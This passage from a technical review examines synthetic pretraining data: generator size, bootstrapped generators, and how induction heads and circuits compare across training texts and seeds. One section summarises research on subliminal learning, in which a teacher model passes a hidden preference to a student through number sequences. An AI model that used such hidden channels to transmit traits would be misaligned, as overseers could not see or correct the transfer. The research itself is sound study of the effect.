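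Leakage can also inflate benchmark scores, since a generator may have trained on the test questions. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the Hugging Face team searched its corpora for word sequences that also appear in the benchmarks. It found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 per billion tokens of the web source. The lower rate in the rephrased text is reassuring, but this kind of search misses questions that a generator reproduces in other words.

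Errors enter most easily when the prompt asks for something the source doesn't contain. *WRAP++* (2026) describes a method where a generator writes questions and answers that link two web documents. When the documents were paired at random, the generator fabricated connections between them, and the text was little better for training than rewrites of single documents. The method therefore uses the structure of the web to find documents that are actually related. A generator has even more room to invent when it writes textbook-style text. Kang and colleagues note that Phi-4's developers acknowledge that this kind of text may have limited factual grounding and a higher risk of false statements.

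### Style and repeated templates

The Hugging Face team also compared text from two generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Both had to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's included a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better.

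The team attributes this to "template collapse", in which a generator follows its format so consistently that its documents become too alike. Of Qwen's 1,000 outputs, 115 began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". Across generator families, more rigid formatting went with lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). SmolLM2's instruction tuning also included rewriting, which could account for some of its advantage.

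Templates could also affect induction heads. If thousands of documents open with the same phrase, a model can store the phrase in its weights and continue it without attending to an earlier copy. But if the training code packs several short documents into one sequence, the phrase repeats within that sequence, and an induction head could help predict it. Text that two generators produce from the same pages could therefore train induction heads to different degrees.

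### Larger generators

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of generator size using Llama-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model rewrote the same kind of web documents using the prompts from the main experiments, once in the Wikipedia style and once as questions and answers. The team then trained about 200 1-billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, with 0.5 to 20 percent of the tokens being synthetic.

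Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator consistently gave lower loss than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator was no better than the 8-billion one. Its question-and-answer text was about as good, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. Kang and colleagues suggest that differences in instruction following, output diversity or style may be responsible, but they did not test these separately.

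The Hugging Face team found that a generator with about 1 billion parameters was enough. The table gives average benchmark scores for models trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them from word problems written by Gemma 3 generators of five sizes.

| Size of the trained model | 270M generator | 1B generator | 4B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
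| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak, but beyond 1 billion parameters the scores show no steady trend. In the third row they fall by 1.22 points and then rise by 1.65, much more than the team's seed variation of at most 0.49 points. That seed variation doesn't include the effect of sampling a new synthetic corpus from the same generator, which might move the scores further.

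Both teams found that very large generators don't help, but they disagree about the generator size at which the benefit stops. Several differences between their experiments could explain the disagreement.

**Source data.** Kang and colleagues rewrote an unfiltered crawl, while the Hugging Face team mostly rewrote highly rated educational pages. The Hugging Face team also compared 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Gemma generators on sources of different quality, and for most prompts the larger one had no consistent advantage. This weakens the explanation that messy pages may need a more capable generator, though even the low-rated pages in that test came from a curated corpus.

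A more demanding prompt can raise the generator size beyond which a larger generator stops helping. With the Guided Rewrite prompt, the generator adopts an expert persona, plans, and then rewrites the page in the original author's voice. Moving from a 1-billion-parameter to a 4-billion-parameter generator with this prompt raised the score from 13.72 to 14.58. Kang and colleagues use simpler prompts, but theirs call for long articles, and a small generator may lose more of a page's content over several hundred tokens.

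Loss averages over many tokens, so it can reveal small differences between generators that noisier benchmarks may miss. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the benchmark gap between the 1-billion and 4-billion generators is 0.25 points, within the range of seed variation. The advantage Kang and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter generator over a 3-billion-parameter one could be real but too small for these benchmarks to show.

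The metric therefore seems the most likely explanation, with some contribution from the prompts. Scoring the same trained models with both metrics would settle the question. The difference between Llama and Gemma is a less likely cause, because generators of about 1 billion parameters from the two families had nearly equal averages over four formats (14.79 and 14.72).

Other families differed more. SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 in that comparison and Qwen 3 averaged 14.49, a gap of about 2 points. No increase in Gemma's size beyond 1 billion parameters raised the average as much, so the choice of model family can matter more than model size.

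Rephrased text from larger generators is mostly no better than text from smaller ones. Larger models generally store more facts, so this suggests that knowledge leakage doesn't cause most of the benefit of rephrasing. But average scores could hide leakage of particular facts, and a study of factual recall would test such facts.

### A generator that learns from the same corpus

A more direct way to rule out outside knowledge is to train the generator only on the documents that the trained model will also see. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, did this in three steps:

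1. They searched the pretraining corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it.
2. They took a model already pretrained on the corpus and trained it further to predict the second document of each pair from the first.
3. They gave this model documents from the corpus and sampled new, related documents from it.

The generator therefore learns the probability of a document $d_2$ given a document $d_1$. Yang and colleagues interpret this with an unobserved concept $c$ that both documents share:

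$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc$$

On this account, the generator infers the concept behind $d_1$ and then writes another document about it. The formula assumes that the two documents are independent once the concept is known, which is only roughly true of real pairs. The generator starts from a source document but is not instructed to preserve its content, so the output is not strictly rephrased or textbook-style text.

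If models trained on this text improve, the improvement can't come from facts in a larger model's training data. The generator wasn't trained on such data, so any true statement it adds must come from the corpus or from a correct guess. Yang and colleagues did use one outside model, a small Qwen3 embedding model that turns documents into vectors for comparison, to find the related pairs. That model affected which documents counted as related, but it generated none of the training text.

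The experiment compares three arms with the same architecture and number of training tokens. The baseline repeats a limited set of natural documents 20 times. The bootstrapped arm replaces some of the repeats with synthetic documents, each used once. A third arm, the "oracle", has access to far more natural text. At the smallest scale, the first two arms have 10 billion tokens of natural text and train on 200 billion. In the bootstrapped arm, 75 billion of the training tokens are synthetic, so it repeats its natural text 12.5 times instead of 20. At the larger scale, the first two arms have 50 billion natural tokens and train on 1 trillion. The bootstrapped arm then uses 125 billion synthetic tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model and 250 billion for the 6-billion-parameter model.

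| Trained model and token budget | Baseline accuracy | Gain from bootstrapping | Gain from more natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | +2.32 | +5.54 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | +0.84 | +1.73 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | +1.32 | +2.26 |

On average across six question-answering benchmarks, bootstrapping provided 42 percent of the oracle's gain in the smallest experiment, nearly half for the 3-billion-parameter model at 1 trillion tokens, and 58 percent for the 6-billion-parameter model. The oracle at the larger scale was trained for about two passes over only 482 billion distinct tokens, but a smaller test suggested that the repetition makes little difference.

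The gains at 1 trillion tokens are small, and scores on individual benchmarks vary a lot. In that smaller test, two models with almost equal averages differed by about 5 points on one benchmark. The matching covers only the final training run and leaves out the compute used to tune the generator and write the synthetic text. Even so, bootstrapping raised the average score at every scale, which is good evidence that synthetic text can help without a more knowledgeable generator.

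A generator can introduce factual errors even without outside knowledge. One forum post about coffee in San Diego names Caffe Calabria as the best coffeehouse and complains about the baristas at Café Lestat, but a synthetic document based on it calls Café Lestat a stand-out with amazing baristas. Using a language model as the judge, Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 1.8 percent of real documents and 15.1 percent of synthetic ones from the smallest experiment. The synthetic rate fell to 8.7 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model at the larger scale and 6.5 percent for the 6-billion-parameter model. A model trained on such text could recall facts less well because it had read contradictory versions of them, even if its recall mechanism was intact.

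### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the design and repeat it with open models. A system prompt instructs a teacher model to love cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The experimenters keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on these outputs, without the prompt about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

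The student in these experiments normally starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the two came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Let both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\delta$ give the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

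$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the student and teacher have the same starting weights, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers may therefore also move the student towards the teacher's answers about animals. If the starting weights differ, the derivatives differ too, and the student's step can point away from the teacher's change. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights, so it applies loosely to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt.

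Nief and colleagues show that even with shared weights the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights $W_0$ and trains a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its responses before fine-tuning. That share rose to 20.8 percent at rank 8 and 50.4 percent at rank 32, then fell to 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

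The effect also depended on the prompt. When the team fine-tuned Qwen with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9 percent at rank 8 when tested with the same prompt, but only 0.9 percent with Qwen's default prompt. To locate the effect, the team used activation patching. They copied feed-forward outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original, which then expressed the preference. Copying works here because the fine-tuned model is the original plus a small correction, unlike two models pretrained separately.

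These results give little reason to expect subliminal transfer in ordinary pretraining, which starts from random weights, trains all of them, and usually uses text from a generator with a different architecture and history. The evidence is not conclusive, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues' full fine-tuning also started from a pretrained model, so it provides only indirect evidence about training from scratch.

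A generator can still pass on traits through the visible content of its text. If its documents often contain certain opinions, phrases or ways of answering, the model trained on them will learn these like any other pattern. The limits of subliminal learning don't rule this out. This concern is closer to the one Microsoft AI raises about imitation.

### What a result from one generator can support

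A result from one generator can refute a general claim more easily than it can establish one. If a model trained only on Mistral-7B's rewrites developed strong induction heads at the usual time, that would refute the claim that synthetic text prevents induction heads from forming. If the heads formed late instead, the delay might come from Mistral-7B's templates or from the way it shortens documents under a particular prompt. The result would support a claim about Mistral-7B's rewrites, but researchers would need to see the same delay with generators from other families before attributing it to rephrased text in general.

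To compare factual recall, researchers also need to know where the tested facts came from. They can test only facts that appear correctly in both the source page and its rewrite, and count how often those facts occur during training in each arm. A bootstrapped generator removes outside knowledge, but researchers still need this check because the generator's errors can lower recall.

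## When two trained models count as having the same mechanism

Suppose a model trained on rephrased text develops induction heads, but later in training than a model of the same design trained on natural text. The two models have the same mechanism if the criterion is whether the heads exist, but not if it is when they formed. Researchers have to choose the criterion before they compare the models. They also need to know how much two models differ when trained on identical text, because different random starting weights alone can put the same circuit in different heads and layers.

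### Four senses of sameness

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which two circuits can correspond: what they do, when in training they develop, where in the model they sit, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. For induction, the definition of the circuit already fixes the connection between its two heads. Weight space is hard to compare across separately trained models. It is also worth asking how much a model's behaviour depends on a circuit, since a model can contain a circuit and barely use it. That leaves four senses for comparing training texts:

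- Presence means that both models contain components that do the job. For induction, the measure is the highest prefix-matching score of any head, with a separate check for copying. For factual recall, it is the size of the activation-patching effect at the subject and at the final token.
- Timing is the emergence point, counted in training tokens. Trott divides the rise in a score between checkpoints by the rise in the logarithm of the training step, and takes the earliest step where this ratio passes a threshold. He averages over many thresholds so that no single cut-off decides the result.
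- Position is the layer, usually as a fraction of the model's depth. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so researchers have to match heads by their attention patterns instead.
- Causal reliance is the damage from ablating the mechanism, beyond the damage from ablating random components.

For induction heads, causal reliance can be written as

$$R = L_{\text{induction}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{random},k}$$

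where $L_{\text{induction}}$ is the loss on repeated tokens with the induction heads disabled. $L_{\text{random},k}$ is the same loss with the $k$-th random set of heads disabled, taking as many heads from each layer as the induction set does.

One random set may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used this kind of control in the open model Pythia-1B. The first random set scored 36 percent on the paper's ablation measure, while eight further sets averaged 8 percent. Further experiments didn't find a consistent reason for the high value. If a comparison used only one random set for each model, an apparent difference in reliance could come entirely from the controls.

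In the following invented example, model N was trained on natural text and model R on rephrased text. Both have 12 layers, and the losses are for repeated tokens in forum posts.

| Measure | Model N | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prefix-matching score | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Emergence point | 2 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens |
| Layers with induction heads | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Loss with the induction heads disabled | 2.3 | 1.3 |
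| Average loss with random heads disabled | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Causal reliance | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Both models have these heads, and in the same positions. But R's heads emerge after twice as many tokens, and R relies on them about a third as much, perhaps because it can predict many of these tokens in another way. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns at the end of training would have found no difference.

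### How much seeds change timing and position

Researchers can judge what counts as a large difference by training models that differ only in random seed. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. He measured how strongly each head attends to the preceding token, as the earlier head in the induction circuit does. Across the models, this attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

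Trott's training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations are high partly because any two scores that start low and rise once will correlate well. The checkpoints nearest the onset are at steps 512 and 1,000, about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, so the data can't show small differences in timing. They would still show a delay like that of model R, which needs twice as many tokens.

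The position of these heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott concludes that when these heads appear is systematic, but where they appear is not. He measured only attention, so the study doesn't show whether models trained from different seeds rely on the heads equally.

Other work on small models is consistent with this. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine seeds of Pythia-14M through 154 checkpoints to see whether heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words arise at similar times and places. According to *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, Rivière and Trott found that the heads most responsible for this ability are in different layers in different seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four seeds of a small model developed similar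 large-scale structure, with highly regular induction patterns in one layer. *PolyPythias* (2025), which released 45 extra Pythia training runs, found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads can be matched between seeds. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 copies of each version of GPT-2 small, which has 12. They then gave every copy the same 100 prompts. If $\bar{s}_{ij}^{(n)}$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of head $i$ in a reference model and head $j$ in the same layer of model $n$, the stability of head $i$ over $N$ models is

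$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j \bar{s}_{ij}^{(n)}$$

where the sum runs over the other $N-1$ models. In one 8-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of heads have a counterpart. It is an average similarity, and because each head simply takes its best match, two heads in the reference model can match the same head elsewhere.

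The amount of seed variation also depends on the training recipe. Replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and usually left perplexity almost unchanged. Longer test prompts made heads look less stable. Researchers who compare natural and synthetic text therefore have to measure seed variation in their own models, with their own prompts, rather than take a figure from another study.

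When models differ in more than the seed, position can diverge much further. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two independently trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, such as a "for" loop, it identified the neurons that were active whenever the concept appeared, then calculated the share that were inactive when the keyword appeared only in a comment, string or variable name.

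The concepts ranked similarly by this share in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. This result, from a single-author preprint, doesn't show that training text caused the difference, since the models also differ in architecture, starting weights and training history.

### Heads that change roles while the algorithm stays

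A mechanism can also move within a single model during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion training tokens. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The circuit for this task includes induction heads and "name-mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

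Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most of the models, and name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads then changed roles. One head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. When a head lost its function, other heads generally took it over.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and compared the damage with the damage from ablating everything that could feed into that step. The heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70 percent of the damage from the full ablation, and the heads for the other steps generally accounted for more than 50 percent. These percentages did not shift sharply when heads changed roles. The algorithm was also broadly similar across model sizes,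 although the circuit in Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used.

These results are a reason not to give a component's position much weight. If a model can replace its name-mover heads and keep the same algorithm, then it may not matter that a rephrased-text model has induction heads in a different layer from its natural-text counterpart.

The point in training at which a model learns a task is more informative. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes learn a task at a similar point because they all train on the same data and so see examples of it equally often. If so, changing the corpus could shift that point, even though changing the model's size or seed hardly does. Their study can't test this because all Pythia models share one dataset. The study also covers only a few tasks, all simple enough for small models.

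### Universal neurons

At the level of individual neurons, the units that make up a feed-forward layer, models trained on the same text have little in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. A search through tens of thousands of candidates will turn up some high correlations by luck. They therefore subtracted the best correlation they could find after randomly mixing the other model's neurons:

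$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a mixed one. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 percent) met this threshold, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

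The cut-off has a large effect on these numbers. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search in GPT-2 small at three points in training. After 300,000 steps, 11.33 percent of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71 percent with 0.5 and 2.41 percent with 0.6. With the 0.5 cut-off, the share had risen from 4.74 percent after 100,000 steps. Over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

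Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Doing this to the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing it to the non-universal ones had little effect, even though they make up about 95 percent of the total. If this surprising result holds, the model's predictions depend mainly on the universal neurons, but other teams should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

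Two models with a low share of universal neurons may still compute the same things, because they may encode the same features along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) presents evidence for this from models no larger than Pythia-70M. Bali and colleagues' results are consistent with it. They used a similarity measure that ignores rotations and found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads.

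Neuron-by-neuron matching is therefore too strict a test of whether different training texts produce the same mechanisms. If only 2 percent of the neurons in a natural-text model had counterparts in a rephrased-text model, that would not be strong evidence that the texts produce different mechanisms, because two natural-text models can match just as poorly.

### Searching for a circuit more than once

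Differences between circuits can also come from the method used to find them. Most automated methods treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. The method scores each edge's importance on a set of prompts, and researchers keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, check a circuit with a faithfulness score:

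$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ in the same model, researchers divide the number of edges in both by the number of edges in either:

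$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 7, there are 13 different edges in total. The overlap is then 7/13, or 0.54, even though each circuit shares 70 percent of its edges with the other.

Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject of the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, which gave 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one of the largest drops, the faithfulness of a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.93 on prompts about the first object in a list to 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

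The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Every circuit contained the top 5 percent of edges, so even the circuits in pairs that transferred neither way shared about 62 percent of their edges. Overlap is therefore a weak indicator of whether two circuits are interchangeable, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative.

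One of the four tasks was to continue a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do. All nine pairs for this task transferred both ways, so the induction circuit seems less sensitive to the choice of prompts than the other circuits. However, the task had only three variants, and the study didn't include factual recall.

High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, because it contained parts of both mechanisms.

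*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* shows that different prompts can lead to different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) question whether even a fixed task has a unique circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a small set of edges that identifies indirect objects with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the right name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1 percent. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

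The penalty explains only part of this. When the team ran the search 20 times without it, changing only the random start, the resulting circuits all shared just 20 edges. Another method found different circuits when the team changed only the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits, all active during normal operation. Their experiments support the claim that many valid circuits exist better than the claim that all of them are active. When a circuit only has to rank one name above another, the search can build it from edges that contribute little in the intact model. When the team used a different search method and required the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340, so part of the variety comes from the looser requirement.

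The experiments also show that ablating one component at a time can miss causal reliance. The team found three edges that together form a small working circuit. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. Induction heads often occur in groups, so a test of reliance should remove the whole group.

Part of the instability is statistical. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes it to importance scores that vary from prompt to prompt, averaging over limited datasets, and the all-or-nothing choice of which edges to keep. The paper acknowledges that a stable core might remain if researchers gave important edges more weight.

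There is evidence of such a core for copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits using words from different frequency bands and identified the parts that recur across the bands. This shared core contained every induction head in Pythia-1B and seven of the eight in Pythia-410M. Rewriting text to make synthetic data changes how often words occur, and the result suggests that such a change, at least at test time, doesn't make a model use different heads for copying.

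### When a difference between training texts counts

A difference between a natural-text model and a synthetic-text model counts as an effect of the text only if it exceeds the differences between seeds of the same model. Suppose three seeds of model N develop induction heads after 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 billion tokens, and three seeds of model R after 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 billion. Every R seed develops them later than every N seed, so the delay is probably real. If the highest prefix-matching scores run from 0.81 to 0.90 for N and from 0.78 to 0.88 for R, the ranges mostly overlap, so there is no evidence that the models differ in whether they have induction heads.

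Researchers have to measure this variation in both arms. The seed studies described here used models trained on natural text, and models trained on synthetic text may not vary by the same amount.

The difference also has to hold on test prompts in both styles. In the invented example, causal reliance on the induction heads was 1.6 for model N and 0.5 for model R when tested on forum posts. If the values on encyclopedia entries are 1.5 for N and 0.6 for R, then R relies less on its induction heads in both styles. If they are 0.6 for N and 1.5 for R, each model relies more on its induction heads in the style it trained on. A researcher who tested only on forum posts would mistake this effect of prompt familiarity for a general weakness of R's induction heads.

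Prefix-matching scores avoid this problem because they are measured on random tokens. Factual recall has no such neutral test, since any question about the Eiffel Tower has to be written in some style. Mixing both styles in one prompt set wouldn't solve the problem, because a search on mixed prompts can merge two mechanisms into one faithful circuit. It is safer to find a circuit for each style within each model and test it on the other style. If the circuits transfer in the natural-text model but not in the rephrased-text model, and this holds across seeds, the training text has changed how the model recalls facts.

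## Text statistics that decide whether induction heads form

Rewriting a page changes many of its properties at once. Researchers have therefore trained small models on data in which they control one property at a time, to find out which properties affect induction heads. Most of this work concerns repetition, because an induction head improves predictions only if the text repeats.

### Origins in image labelling

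Chan and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of training data lead a transformer to learn from its context. Their models received sequences of images paired with labels and had to label a final image. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises the results. Models relied more on the context when the sequences were "bursty", with similar items in clusters, when images within a class varied, and when class membership was not fixed. The same properties made the models worse at storing labels in their weights. Models learned well both from context and in their weights only when the distribution was skewed, with a few very common labels and many rare ones.

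If the result carries over from images to text, a rewrite that removes repetition might weaken induction heads, which use the context, and improve factual recall, which uses the weights.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task to study why induction heads appear so suddenly. Each sequence has two labelled images, then a third from the same class as one of them. The labels are random in every sequence, so a model has to copy the right one from the context. The two-layer models first learned to guess between the two labels, with 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to almost 100 percent as induction heads formed.

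Singh and colleagues held chosen activations at set values throughout training (clamping) and identified three subcircuits. Each develops smoothly, but together they may cause the jump seen when induction heads form. One copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed to be easy. Changing the data changed when the jump happened, which the team attributes to the data's effect on each subcircuit.

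A change in training text could therefore delay induction heads by slowing only one of their subcircuits. This is another reason to measure copying separately from attention.

### Repetition frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues replaced burstiness with two quantities that anyone can count in ordinary text. Repetition frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens in a context window that have already occurred in that window. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. For a window $s$ of $|s|$ tokens, they calculate

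$$P_A = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w}\max(c(w,s)-1,\,0), \qquad P_B = \frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b,s)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w,s)-1,\,0)}$$

where $c(w,s)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs and $c(b,s)$ is the number of times the pair of adjacent tokens $b$ occurs.

In the invented line "Harrow Street bridge is shut, Harrow Street bridge gear broke", with each word counted as a token, three of the ten tokens are repeats, so $P_A$ is 0.3. Two of those three are followed by the same word as before, in "Harrow Street" and "Street bridge", so $P_B$ is 2/3. A generator model might rewrite the line as "Harrow Street bridge is shut because its lifting gear broke", which also has ten words but no repeats. $P_A$ is then zero, and an induction head has nothing to copy.

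Because the first occurrence of each token doesn't count, $P_A$ equals one minus the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens in the window. Studies of writing style often report a similar ratio, though usually for whole documents or samples.

### The boundary between heads and no heads

To vary frequency and reliability separately, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text that they could control token by token. They counted how often each token follows each other token in CC-100, a corpus of web pages, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. The sequences have roughly the same word pairs as English but no meaning. The first half of each sequence contains no repeated tokens, and the second half repeats tokens and pairs at the chosen rates.

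They trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on each of 60 combinations of $P_A$ and $P_B$, and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. A simple formula fits these scores well:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A + 1.251\ln P_B + 2.322)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when its input is zero. Setting the inner bracket to zero therefore gives the line along which the predicted score is 0.5:

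$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

On this line, the required reliability is about 0.89 if one token in a hundred is a repeat ($P_A = 0.01$), about 0.37 if one in ten is, and about 0.20 if half are.

Reliability has the larger coefficient in the formula, 1.251 compared with 0.472. If reliability were halved, the text would need about six times as many repeated tokens to compensate.

Two of the 60 combinations show the difference. With $P_A = 0.1$ and $P_B = 0.9$, a thousand tokens contain 100 repeats, and 90 of them are followed by the same token as before. With the values swapped, a thousand tokens contain 900 repeats, and 90 of them are followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, even though both have the same number of repeated pairs.

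A likely reason is that a head that always copies would be right 90 times out of 100 in the first case but only 90 times out of 900 in the second. Training reduces prediction error, so it would strengthen such a head only in the first case. Aoyama and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

When both values were 0.9, the heads attended strongly to the correct token but contributed less to its logit than heads trained on some less repetitive data.

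### Word frequencies and word categories

Natural text has other regularities that might matter. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. Words also fall into categories, such as colours, whose members appear in similar contexts.

Aoyama and colleagues tested these properties with nine artificial languages. Each is a Markov process, defined by a table that gives the probability of the next token from the current one. The token frequencies followed Zipf's law, a bell curve or a flat distribution. The next token depended on the current one in only some of the languages, and some of those also had categories of tokens with similar followers. The team then varied the rate of repetition in the sampled text.

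When $P_A$ and $P_B$ were both 0.1, induction heads did not form in models trained on any of the languages. When both were 0.9, they formed for every language in which the next token depended on the current one. The shape of the frequency distribution and the presence of categories made no difference in either case.

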